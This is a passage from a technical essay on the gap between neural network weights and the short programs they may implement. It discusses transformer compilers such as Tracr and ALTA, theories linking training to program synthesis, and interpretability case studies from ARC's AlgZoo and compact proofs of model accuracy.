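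Compilation thus proves that a network's weights can contain much less information than their full listing suggests. It does not prove that trained weights have short programs, because a compiler produces weights from programs and doesn't guarantee that weights from another source have a short program. The counting argument for grids of answers also applies to weights. There are 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings of 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, so almost none of them can have a short program. Training does not choose among these settings at random, so the count doesn't rule out short programs in trained networks, but evidence for them has to come from studying those networks.

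The gap is also easy to enlarge on purpose, because rotating the residual stream, or applying any other invertible change of basis, leaves the network's function unchanged up to rounding. In the compiled `frac_prevs` network, one can multiply everything entering the stream by a random invertible 14 × 14 matrix and everything a layer reads from it by the inverse. The existing weight matrices can absorb both, so the number of weights stays the same.

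The exact weights now need a longer description, however, because it must include the random matrix as well as the source and the compiler. The matrix adds 196 numbers, which at 32 bits each take 6,272 bits, about eight times the length of the source. Most of the zeros in the weights are gone, and the dimensions no longer match the variables. Lindner and colleagues suggest changing the basis as a way to obscure a compiled program.

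A wider stream leaves room for as many arbitrary numbers as one likes. If the 14 dimensions are spread over 1,000, there are 27,804 numbers to choose freely, or about 890,000 bits. Someone who then recovered the three-line program could report a very large gap, but nearly all of it would come from choices that don't affect the answers.

### Known programs in more realistic weights

Compiled networks are useful test cases for researchers who study trained networks, because the program in each one is known, but a method that works on them may be relying on their tidiness. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same programs. Of the 86 models in the collection, 85 are based on Tracr programs. The other follows a simplified version of a mechanism that researchers had found in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "When John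 and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to".

The training method pairs each component of the compiled network with a component of the new one. It runs both networks on one input but replaces the outputs of one pair with the outputs those components would have on a second input. If the two networks then give different answers, the method penalises the new one. This alone would allow unpaired components to contribute to the answer, so the method also swaps their outputs and penalises any change in the answer. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until they passed both tests every time on held-out inputs.

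For `frac_prevs`, the researchers compared the weights of one MLP matrix in the new network, Tracr's network and an ordinarily trained network. The new network's weight distribution was much closer to the ordinarily trained network's than to Tracr's, where most weights are zero. The new networks also behaved more like ordinarily trained ones when the researchers removed components that an automatic search had classified as irrelevant.

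These models show that realistic-looking weights can carry out a short, known program. Because the training objective imposed that program, they are not evidence of how often ordinary training produces such weights. Regenerating the weights now requires the training script and its random seed as well as the source program and compiler.

The same technique can produce many networks for one program. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each program. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

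### What RASP and Tracr cannot express

RASP programs return definite answers, whereas a language model returns a probability for every possible next token. A RASP selector either marks a position or doesn't, while a trained head can divide its attention in any proportion. RASP also has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

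Tracr adds some restrictions to RASP. The most technical is that programs can't freely join selectors with "or", as RASP allows. The natural way to build such a selector is to add the scores of the two selectors, so that a position gets 2 if it satisfies both and 1 if it satisfies only one. But Tracr multiplies scores by 100 before the softmax, so positions with a score of 2 would take almost all the attention from those with a score of 1. Lindner and colleagues prove that, outside some special cases, no other choice of scores solves the problem. A programmer can get around it by combining variables into pairs, but this multiplies the number of dimensions. With such changes, Tracr can compile programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper.

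*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new language and compiler that removed two of the limits. ALTA programs can contain loops, which the compiler implements by using the same weights in every layer. One example determines whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own bit, and only the first counts as finished. In each layer, the first unfinished position combines its bit with the result on its left and becomes finished. For the input 1, 0, 1, the results after two layers are 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means the number of ones is even. A string of N bits takes N − 1 layers, so longer strings need more layers but no new weights.

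ALTA also replaces Tracr's dense tables with a list of rules, each with its own unit in the MLP. To recognise 10,000 five-letter words, a program would need a table of 26⁵ entries (about 11.9 million) to cover every letter combination, but only one rule per word. Shaw and colleagues used ALTA to write programs for addition and for SCAN, a test in which a model translates short commands into sequences of actions. Compiling these programs does not show whether training would find the same weights. ALTA still cannot express probabilities, and it has limited support for arithmetic on real numbers.

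### Compiling processors and language models

Some compilers produce networks that can run other programs. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compiled a language of condition-and-action rules into a modified transformer that has only attention layers. They showed that the language is Turing-universal, meaning it can express any computation a computer can perform, given enough time and memory. *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey from January 2026, still listed the scale of programs and the variety of operations among the field's significant limitations.

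Language models can now do some of this work without a compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they received a description of a game and its source code and wrote the weights of a small network to play it. One of these networks had 20,486 weights, only 815 of them non-zero. Ordinary programs that the same language models wrote for the game scored higher than the networks. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) presents another method that needs no intermediate language.

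Much larger compiled programs appeared in 2026. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes two projects by Divyansh Agrawal that add a working processor to an existing language model, Qwen3.5-4B, as extra layers. The second, QwenPU, can run a separate language model with 260,000 weights as a program. It is extremely slow because the host model must process about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story that the inner model writes.

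Chawla and Dhiman avoided the processor by compiling a trained story generator directly into 40 extra layers of the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. To make this possible, they trained the generator with small integer weights and units that output only 0 or 1. A transformer can reproduce such a unit exactly. If z is the unit's input, θ its threshold and relu the usual cut-off at zero, then for whole numbers

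relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ)

is 1 when z is at least θ and 0 otherwise. The host's 16-bit number format represents whole numbers exactly only up to 256, so the generator's sums also had to stay within a limited range. The result needs one host token per character, and in test runs of 300 characters it matched the original generator exactly. It predicts text less well than the model that QwenPU runs, at 1.145 bits per character against 0.894.

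The combined model is 18.1 gigabytes. The host alone would need about 1.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so compilation added about 16.5 gigabytes, some of it zeros that pad the host's matrices to the new width. Based on the published sizes of its layers, the story generator's weights would fit into about 5.4 megabytes, roughly 3,000 times less than compilation added. The compiler creates this gap. The story generator is still not a short program, because its source consists of millions of learned numbers and compiling them provides no shorter description of what they do.

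## The view that short programs are what training usually finds

A compiler can put a short program into a transformer's weights because somebody wrote the program first. According to the first of the three views, ordinary training usually produces one too, even though nobody supplied it.

### Training as a search for programs

Zachary Furman, who hopes to formalize the idea mathematically, set out this view at length in 2026. He proposes that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis, the search for a program that explains the data. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight, but no computer can carry it out. Furman suspects that training reaches similar results by adjusting numbers a little at a time instead of trying out programs. He doesn't claim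 the idea as his own, and describes it as common among researchers at the leading AI companies.

He uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each read only a few inputs. A logic gate reads two or three bits, and a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads one cell of its tape at a time. The limit is essential because a piece that read every input could look up the answer. Besides modular addition, his main example is the image classifier InceptionV1, in which researchers traced a car detector back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object, as a program calls one subroutine from several places.

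Furman distinguishes the parameters (the weights), the effective program they implement, and the function that program computes. Different weights can implement the same program. For instance, if a unit never switches on, changing its output weights doesn't change the program. Different programs can also compute the same function, as a lookup table and the Fourier algorithm do for addition modulo 113. Furman claims that training finds simple effective programs. He compares a network's architecture to a type of chip made of a generic grid of logic blocks, which an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Every configuration file for the chip has the same length, but some describe a tiny circuit and leave most of the grid unused.

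### Why most networks look unreadable

Furman admits that clean, complete results like the one for modular addition are very rare, and that current methods explain only a small part of a real language model. He thinks other networks also contain programs, but ones that are harder to read. The addition network is shallow and was trained with a penalty on large weights, and he thinks these constraints forced its program into an unusually legible form.

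Furman's analogy is the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran Atari games. In 2017, Jonas and Kording studied it with neuroscience methods, such as recording the activity of single transistors and disabling them to see how each game changed. They learned little about how the chip works, although it was certainly running programs. A game's variables and subroutines don't correspond to single transistors, and one transistor may help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound. Single units in neural networks also often respond to several unrelated things, which Furman takes as a sign that the program is organised at some other level.

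The chip analogy is a good answer to the argument that the programs cannot be there because nobody has found them, but it is not evidence that they are there. We know about the chip's programs because people wrote them, and a network without any short program might look just as messy. Furman accepts that reverse engineering cannot settle the question yet, so he also looks for indirect evidence.

Some of the evidence for this view comes from a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They trained the same image classifier on correct labels and on random ones. It fitted both almost perfectly, but only the version trained on correct labels did well on new images. A search for the simplest program that fits the data would give the same result, because correct labels follow a rule, while random labels have to be listed one by one. But so would any learning method that prefers simple functions,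 however the network computes them.

Furman also argues from the number of weights. To approximate arbitrary smooth functions, a network needs a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, yet networks of practical size can classify photographs with a million pixels. The functions they learn must therefore have some special structure, and he thinks they break down into small steps. His explanation is plausible, but the argument only shows that the program is short compared with a lookup table. A program with a billion small steps would be consistent with the argument and could take as much space to write down as the weights.

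### Isn't every network already a program?

A reader of Furman's argument objected to the word "program". In algorithmic information theory, a program is any string that makes a universal machine compute a function, so a list of weights with a short interpreter is one. All networks with the same architecture then have programs of the same length, and training cannot select for shorter ones. The reader suggested that "finding short programs" means "finding simple functions", those of low Kolmogorov complexity, because how well a network does on new inputs depends only on the function it computes. The reader also doubted that simplicity is enough to explain generalisation, since the choice of architecture affects how well networks generalise.

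Furman agreed that a claim about performance on new inputs is a claim about the function, but he kept the concept of the effective program because of how training works. A simple function has a short program somewhere, but each training step depends only on the current weights and those close to them. Two networks that give identical answers may change in different ways under further training, so the function alone cannot explain how training proceeds.

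A large gap requires only the reader's weaker claim. But that claim doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the short program by examining the weights, since the network may use a different method, as the addition network does. Furman's stronger claim implies that there is something to find, but it depends on a term that nobody has defined. He acknowledges that one can gradually change the weights of a network that implements one program until it implements another, with no obvious point at which the first program stops and the second begins. He hopes that singular learning theory, which studies weight changes that leave a network's behaviour the same, will help define the term.

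### A prediction about longer inputs

The length-generalisation conjecture is easier to test because it names the language in which the program has to be short. As *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* states it, a transformer that writes its output one token at a time, and that has become nearly perfect on its training distribution, is likely to give correct answers on longer inputs if three conditions hold:

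- A single transformer, with one fixed setting of its weights, can do the task at every length.
- A programmer can write this solution in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP meant to contain only what transformers learn easily.
- The training examples are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

In one task, counting, a model given 2 and 5, for example, has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A correct program copies the first number and keeps adding one to its latest output until it reaches the second number, and none of these steps depends on the length of the sequence. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on sequences of 100. If every training sequence had ended at the number 50, a simpler program that ignored the second number and always stopped at 50 would also have fit the training data, so the third condition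 would have failed.

The reasoning is that algorithms a transformer can represent simply are also easy for it to learn. The researchers offer a stronger version as a toy model, in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. The conjecture only predicts which tasks will work. It does not imply that the trained weights resemble compiled ones, which would need to be tested by decompiling them.

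The predictions were mostly right. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting, finding the most frequent item and copying a sequence without repeats among the tasks on which transformers generalised to longer inputs. Transformers failed on addition, parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) and copying with repeats, for which nobody knew a RASP-L program. Most persuasively, when the researchers changed the format of addition and parity so that short programs existed, transformers generalised on the new versions. The failures are weaker evidence, because "no short program" only means that the researchers couldn't write one.

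*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) expresses doubt that having a short program makes a task easy to learn. It suggests that a small transformer might happen to find the program, but that a large one with random starting weights would mix many computations together chaotically. The experiments above are some evidence against this expectation.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives a formal version of this view, proving that transformers generalise to longer inputs on any function with a program in C-RASP, a relative of RASP. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), the guarantee holds under a specific formal model of training. The guarantee also puts no limit on how many examples training might need. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) discusses a family of parity tasks on which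 the theory predicts success, which apparently contradicts experience, and suggests that success might come only after an astronomically large number of examples. No algorithm can compute a limit on the number of examples needed for C-RASP as a whole, but the paper derives limits for two restricted versions.

### Small weights and short programs

Training often includes weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves a theorem connecting small weights with short programs. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same attention and MLP layers repeatedly and gain one blank position at each step to use as memory. Every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed number δ and stays below a fixed maximum.

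Let S be the smallest sum of squared weights, in units of δ², of any such network that produces a given string, and let K be the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Then

S ≈ K / log₂ K,

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The same holds for functions.

The proof has two halves, which are easiest to follow if every non-zero weight is δ or −δ, so that S is the number of non-zero weights. First, suppose a network has m of them. Units with no incoming weights do nothing, and without them no matrix has more than about m rows or columns. Specifying a weight then takes about log₂ m bits for its column and a few more for its row and value. The list of weights and a fixed simulator form a program for the string, so K is at most about m·log₂ m, and m must be at least about K / log₂ K. In the second half, Musat stores the shortest program in the positions of the non-zero weights in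 a large, mostly empty matrix. Each weight's position encodes about log₂ K bits. The rest of the network reads the matrix entry by entry and runs the program, as a general-purpose computer would.

It follows that with a penalty of the right strength, the network with the lowest penalised loss is close to the best possible compression of the training data, at least for very complex tasks. This is a striking result for a common training technique, but the restriction to very complex tasks is serious. Even for a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, while the matrix in Musat's construction would have about 375,000. The theorem gives no useful estimate for a program of 72 bits, and it does not cover ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers. A network like the one in the proof would also be hard to read, because its program is encoded in a pattern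 of zeros.

### The shortest network that fits the data

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) defines a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, "if" statements and loops, and shows how to turn each program into a feedforward network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. A loop becomes many copies of the same group of layers. The paper's notation for networks can list a repeated group once with a count, so short programs become networks with short descriptions.

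Now suppose that a program with L statements and V variables labels n random examples, and that no variable ever exceeds B. Of all the networks that fit the examples perfectly, take the one with the shortest description. Its average error on a new example is at most

C · L³V² · ln B / n,

where C is a constant that Chatterjee and Sudijono don't specify.

The proof is a counting argument. The network built from the program fits the examples, so of all the networks that fit them, the one with the shortest description has a description no longer than that network's. Only a finite number of networks have descriptions that short. A network that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a two in a billion chance of fitting 2,000 random examples. With enough examples, it is unlikely that any of these networks fits them all if it is inaccurate.

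Their main example is a program that checks whether a number up to N is prime by multiplying all pairs of smaller numbers. It has 11 statements and 9 variables, and B is N². If C were 1, the bound would be useless for numbers up to a million, because it would require more examples than there are numbers. For numbers up to a trillion, about 600 million examples would guarantee an average error below 1%, whereas always answering "not prime" is wrong nearly 4% of the time. The shortest network thus learns to recognise primes from a tiny fraction of the numbers, without being designed to. The counting argument doesn't depend much on neural networks, and would work equally well for the shortest Python program that fits the data.

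### The best network and the one that training reaches

Both theorems are about the best network among networks of every size. Training starts from one random setting of the weights in one architecture and changes them in small steps that tend to reduce the loss. It can reach a network that fits all the examples but is far longer than the shortest, as happened when the addition network had only memorised its training pairs. Chatterjee and Sudijono know of no general way to find their shortest network except brute-force search, and they make no claims about networks trained by gradient methods.

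Musat also proves nothing about the course of training. No algorithm could find the smallest-norm network for every string, because the norms would give good estimates of Kolmogorov complexity for all sufficiently complex strings, and no algorithm can produce such estimates. Random starting weights don't obviously favour short programs either. Musat shows that if one draws the weights of ever larger looped networks independently from the same distribution, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost none ever produce any output.

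Weight decay can push training away from a memorised solution, and Furman credits it with doing so in the addition network. He considers it unclear how far that explanation extends to other networks, so experiments on what training finds are needed to answer the question.

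## The view that short programs are the exception

Most of the trained networks described so far learned tasks with a short rule. According to the second of the three views, this explains most of the success in finding programs, and there is little reason to expect a short program in a transformer trained on a task without such a rule.

### How researchers choose their examples

Anyone testing a method for reading networks needs to know the right answer, so it makes sense to train the network on a task with a known rule. Nanda and colleagues chose addition modulo 113, and Weiss and colleagues chose tasks such as reversing and sorting. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series of small networks for readers to reverse-engineer, uses similar tasks. In one puzzle the network predicts how many distinct symbols a sequence of ten contains, and in another it predicts the largest number in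 a list. In Python these rules are `len(set(x))` and `max(x)`, which take 88 and 48 bits. If the network has learned its task, we have a short program for its function before anyone looks at the weights.

The networks are also unusual. Even Furman, who thinks training usually finds programs, says the addition network is legible because it is shallow and was trained with a penalty on large weights.

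Some studies also select among networks after training. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) trained transformers with various settings and, for each task, kept the one that did best on longer inputs. On formal languages, most of the networks that generalised to longer inputs could be converted into programs, according to the study's test. But if the length-generalisation conjecture is right, these are the networks most likely to have a short program.

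The selection argument weakens the evidence that short programs are common, but it is not evidence that they are rare. Estimating how common they are would require choosing tasks without regard to whether a short rule exists. Many of those tasks would have no known program to check the result against.

### Counting functions and programs

The counting argument about grids of answers applies to any function picked at random, and it also shows how rare a saving of a given size is. Suppose the lookup table of a function takes N bits, so that there are 2ᴺ different functions with tables of that size. A program more than c bits shorter than the table has at most N − c − 1 bits. The number of strings of that length or less is

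1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ⁻ᶜ − 1.

Each program computes at most one function, so fewer than 2ᴺ⁻ᶜ of the 2ᴺ functions, or fewer than one in 2ᶜ, have such a program. The argument works for any programming language, as long as the language is chosen before the function.

For 113-by-113 grids of answers, N is about 87,087. At most about one grid in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than its table, and fewer than one in 10²⁶⁰ has a program more than 1% shorter. The program for addition takes 72 bits, and fewer than one grid in 2⁸⁷⁰¹³ has a program that short.

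Almost no grid has a short program, even if the program may get up to 10% of the answers wrong. About 2¹⁴⁷⁰⁰ grids agree with any given grid on at least 90% of the answers, so each program then matches that many grids instead of one. All the programs of up to 1,000 bits together still match fewer than one grid in 2⁷¹⁰⁰⁰.

By the same argument, a network trained on a random grid until it reproduces every answer has no short program. Zhang and colleagues showed with randomly labelled images that training can produce functions of this kind. Short programs can therefore be the rule only for networks trained on data with some regularity.

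Its supporters can reply that this is the only case that matters, because real tasks are not drawn at random from all possible functions. Photographs, sentences and sums all have regularities. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the regularities give the whole function a short program, not just one shorter than its table. Suppose a grid follows (a+b)%113 except at 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, where the answers are random. By the same kind of counting, almost every such grid needs a program of about 11,900 bits, nearly all of them used to list the exceptions. This is about a seventh of the table's length but 165 times the length of the rule. The text that language models learn from may well be similar, since it contains both rules of grammar and arbitrary facts, such as people's birthplaces. Chatterjee and Sudijono's theorem does not settle the matter, because it starts from a program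 that labels the data and requires more examples the longer that program is.

The reply also assumes that the network has learned the rule behind its training data. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes a transformer that apparently had not. Stephen Casper had published the trained model and asked others to find both the function that labelled its training data and the mechanism it uses. The solvers say they understood the mechanism but did not find the labelling function. They argue that recovering that function from the network is infeasible because the network never learned it.

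### Second largest of two, three and ten numbers

The strongest evidence that networks are hard to explain even when their tasks are simple comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton published in January 2026, presents recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that ARC considers more or less understood has 32 weights.

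ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the list 4, 9, 7, that is the third position. The Python program `x.index(sorted(x)[-2])` does this task in 22 characters, or 176 bits.

These networks are recurrent, meaning they read their input one number at a time, and they have no attention. Between steps, a network keeps a short list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step it takes weighted sums of the old hidden state and the new input, and replaces negative results with zero. After the last step, another set of weighted sums gives a score for each position.

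| Numbers in the list | Hidden units | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden units) |

ARC sets a demanding standard for explanations. An explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on random inputs. In practice, ARC checks whether this estimate is as close as one from random inputs using the same amount of computation. ARC also has a stricter test, surprise accounting, which counts bits.

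With two numbers, x and y, the second largest is the smaller one. The hand-built network shows the method most clearly. After the first step, its two hidden units hold relu(x) and relu(−x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Subtracting the second from the first gives x, so the second step can compute relu(y − x) and relu(x − y). The first position's score is relu(y − x) − relu(x − y), which equals y − x, and the second position's score is x − y. For 3 and 5, the hidden units hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

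The trained network's weights have the same signs, but their sizes don't match as neatly. The difference between its two scores is a·x − b·y, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four of the regions, it is enough to check which of a and b is larger. The line x = y runs through the other two, so a and b have to be almost equal there. In the trained network they agree to about one part in 2,048. The boundary between its two answers is therefore slightly tilted from the line x = y, which leaves two thin wedges where the network is wrong. Together the wedges cover about one part in 2π × 2,048 of the plane, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Getting an estimate this accurate by running the network would take tens of thousands of inputs.

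Checking every region does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For much deeper networks, the explanation would take more bits than the weights. For the network with 32 weights, ARC reduced the number of cases by using approximate symmetries in the weights. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as random sampling, although ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network.

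### Where the analysis stopped

The model with 432 weights had far too many cases to check, so ARC looked for hidden units with a recognisable role. The values of units 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far, provided it is positive. At each step, unit 2 takes the sum of the two units' old values, and unit 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the inputs 3, 1, 5, the two units hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 0, then 3 and 2, so their sum is 3, then 3, then 5.

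Three other units use these values. Unit 7 approximately computes the largest number so far minus the latest one. Units 6 and 1 do the same but leave the second-latest and third-latest number, respectively, out of the maximum. These features are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if it was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maximums and gets 99% of answers right.

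The hand-built network, however, needs 22 hidden units, and the trained one has only 16. ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. Most of the 11 units outside the analysis have denser connections, and errors in the approximate formulas matter more for the more complex units. ARC therefore had a partial description of the network but no adequate estimate of its accuracy, and it considers producing such an estimate a formidable research challenge.

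This network is not legible, even though it has about 500 times fewer weights than the addition network and was trained with a small penalty on large weights. This is evidence that small size alone does not make a network legible. The addition network may be easier to read because its task has so much symmetry.

Readers worked on the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that a simple formula explains 99.2% of the variance in the values of units 1, 6, 7 and 8, though only about 95% for some subsets. The formula is a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

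A second reader, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy. But when he set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, the network got every answer right, which suggests that its errors come from interference by the other eight numbers. He found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A correction about a quarter as large indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second largest.

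Keane was asked to turn this into an estimate of accuracy based on the weights, so he worked out which units are active at each step. Once the active units are fixed, the remaining steps are matrix multiplications that can be combined into a single matrix. This matrix depends on the positions of the two largest numbers, and ten positions give 90 ordered pairs. When the largest number comes before the second largest, three directions explain 94% to 98% of the variance in the scores. In the opposite order, one direction explains 87% to 93%. These results make a shorter account seem possible. Keane had earlier called his description lengthy, with "a fair amount of hand waving", and he wasn't sure that the matrices were what he had been asked for.

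### No short program, or no short explanation?

These examples bear on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that no short program describes a network's function, meaning the answers it gives. The second is that no short account explains how its weights compute those answers. The first claim implies the second, because a complete short account of the computation could be run as a program. But a network may use a complicated mechanism to compute a function that a short program describes, so the second claim can be true when the first is false.

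The counting argument is about functions, while *AlgZoo* is mainly about mechanisms, since the 22-character program already describes the task. At 32 bits each, the network's 432 weights take 13,824 bits, about 79 times as many as the program. Someone who needs only the right answer for most lists can use the program instead of the network, even though nobody can fully explain the network. The program doesn't reproduce the network's errors, which occur in 4.7% of cases, and it is unclear whether those errors have a short description.

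*AlgZoo* is also limited as evidence about mechanisms. A few people's failure to find a short explanation does not show that none exists. ARC's detailed examples are recurrent networks, which reuse their weights at every step. In *Competing with sampling*, an earlier post about its research programme, ARC expects this reuse to make the average output of random networks much harder to estimate. Transformers usually have different weights in each layer, so this difficulty may not fully carry over to them.

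ARC's test also differs from a search for short programs, because a network without a short program can pass a version of the test. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights without running them. Such a network with four hidden layers of 256 units has 327,680 random weights, which almost certainly have no short description. Yet the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It does not yet work for trained networks, where particular departures from randomness can matter much more.

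ARC's expectations give some support to the view that short programs are the exception. ARC thinks that neural networks in general contain structures "far too complex to allow for a full human understanding", and that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard to read. It wants algorithms, rather than people, to find and use such explanations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives a "less than 50-50" chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. These are judgements rather than results, and a good explanation in this sense does not have to be short.

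## The view that the gap depends on what the short description must account for

A program can be short because it leaves things out, so according to the third view, the gap for a network has no definite size until someone specifies what the short description must reproduce and counts the bits needed to supply the rest.

The size of the gap for the addition network varies widely with what the description must reproduce. If only the network's answers matter, the 72-bit expression is enough, and the weights are about 100,000 times longer. If the description must also name the key frequencies, the Fourier program takes 1,760 bits, and the weights are about 4,100 times longer. If it must reproduce all 1.4 million logits at 32 bits each, a plain list would take 46 million bits. The sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance, but this saves only about 2.2 bits per logit, so the list of corrections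 still takes about 43 million bits. The weights produce every logit exactly and take 7.25 million bits, so they are the shorter description in this case.

### The largest of four numbers

A network that makes mistakes has a remainder even when the short description must account only for its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP layer and a residual stream 32 numbers wide. The networks differ only in their random seeds, and on average they answer 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

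They all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, whatever the order of the list. It then copies what it attends to into the output scores. For the input 10, 40, 41, 3, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so 41 gets the highest score. With three 40s and one 41, the 41 gets only 53% of the attention, so other influences on the scores can more easily change the output.

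The bit counts below follow from the matrix sizes and do not appear in the paper. The position embedding has 4 × 32 weights, the token embedding and the unembedding have 64 × 32 each, and the head has four 32 × 32 matrices. The total is 8,320 weights, or 266,240 bits at 32 bits per weight. A lookup table stores a 6-bit answer (one of 64) for each of 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which takes about 101 million bits.

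| Description | Addition modulo 113 | Largest of four |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at 32 bits each | 7,254,016 bits | 266,240 bits |
| Lookup table | about 87,000 bits | about 101 million bits |
| Python expression | 72 bits | 48 bits |

The table is 83 times shorter than the weights for addition but 378 times longer here, because its size grows with the number of possible inputs while the number of weights hardly changes. A version for twenty numbers would need only 512 more weights, but its table would take about 8 × 10³⁶ bits.

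The expression `max(x)` is about 5,500 times shorter than the weights, but it describes the task rather than the network, which gets some inputs wrong. At the average accuracy, the network fails on about 13,400 of the 16.8 million inputs. Identifying these takes about 157,000 bits, and recording the network's wrong answer for each takes another 80,000. The expression and the list of exceptions together take about 238,000 bits, which is shorter than the weights by a factor of only 1.1.

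Both figures could be lower. One could round the weights, and the errors may follow a pattern that would shorten the list. For instance, the copying step is least reliable for numbers below about 7. But someone would have to find such a pattern before it could save any bits.

### What it costs to prove that a program fits

Gross and colleagues quantify the remainder differently, by asking how much computation it takes to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a given figure. Each of their proofs combines a theorem about all networks of this design with a calculation on one network's weights. The calculation is much longer than the theorem part, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

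The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and requires no understanding of the network.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head only takes averages, which closely ties the network's scores for a mixed list to its scores for simpler lists. To show that the network answers 10, 40, 41, 3 correctly, the proof only has to check lists made up of the largest number, the last number and one of the others, such as 41, 3 and 10. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. The proof certifies 95.3% because it also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers.

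The shortest proofs rely on more of the mechanism. They group all numbers well below the largest together and use a worst-case bound on how the head copies them. Some also replace the attention scores, which depend on pairs of numbers, with a single score for each number.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
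| Check lists of up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also use one attention score per number | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Also limit the error in those scores by a cheaper method | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The network is equally accurate in every row. What falls is the share of that accuracy that the proof can guarantee.

The last column counts the free numbers that a description would still have to specify if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were exactly right. The brute-force proof uses no such assumptions, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The second proof splits the network into five matrices with 12,800 entries in total. This is more than the network's 8,320 weights because each of the three largest matrices is a product of smaller ones.

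In the last two rows, much of what remains is the copying matrix, which has 64 × 64 = 2¹² entries. Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to verify the copying without computing the whole matrix. Half of the explanation "attend to the larger numbers and copy them" is therefore still a table, even though it sounds like a full account of the network.

The short proofs scale well. For lists of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the proof in the second row still certified 88% in under two minutes.

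### Small errors without a pattern

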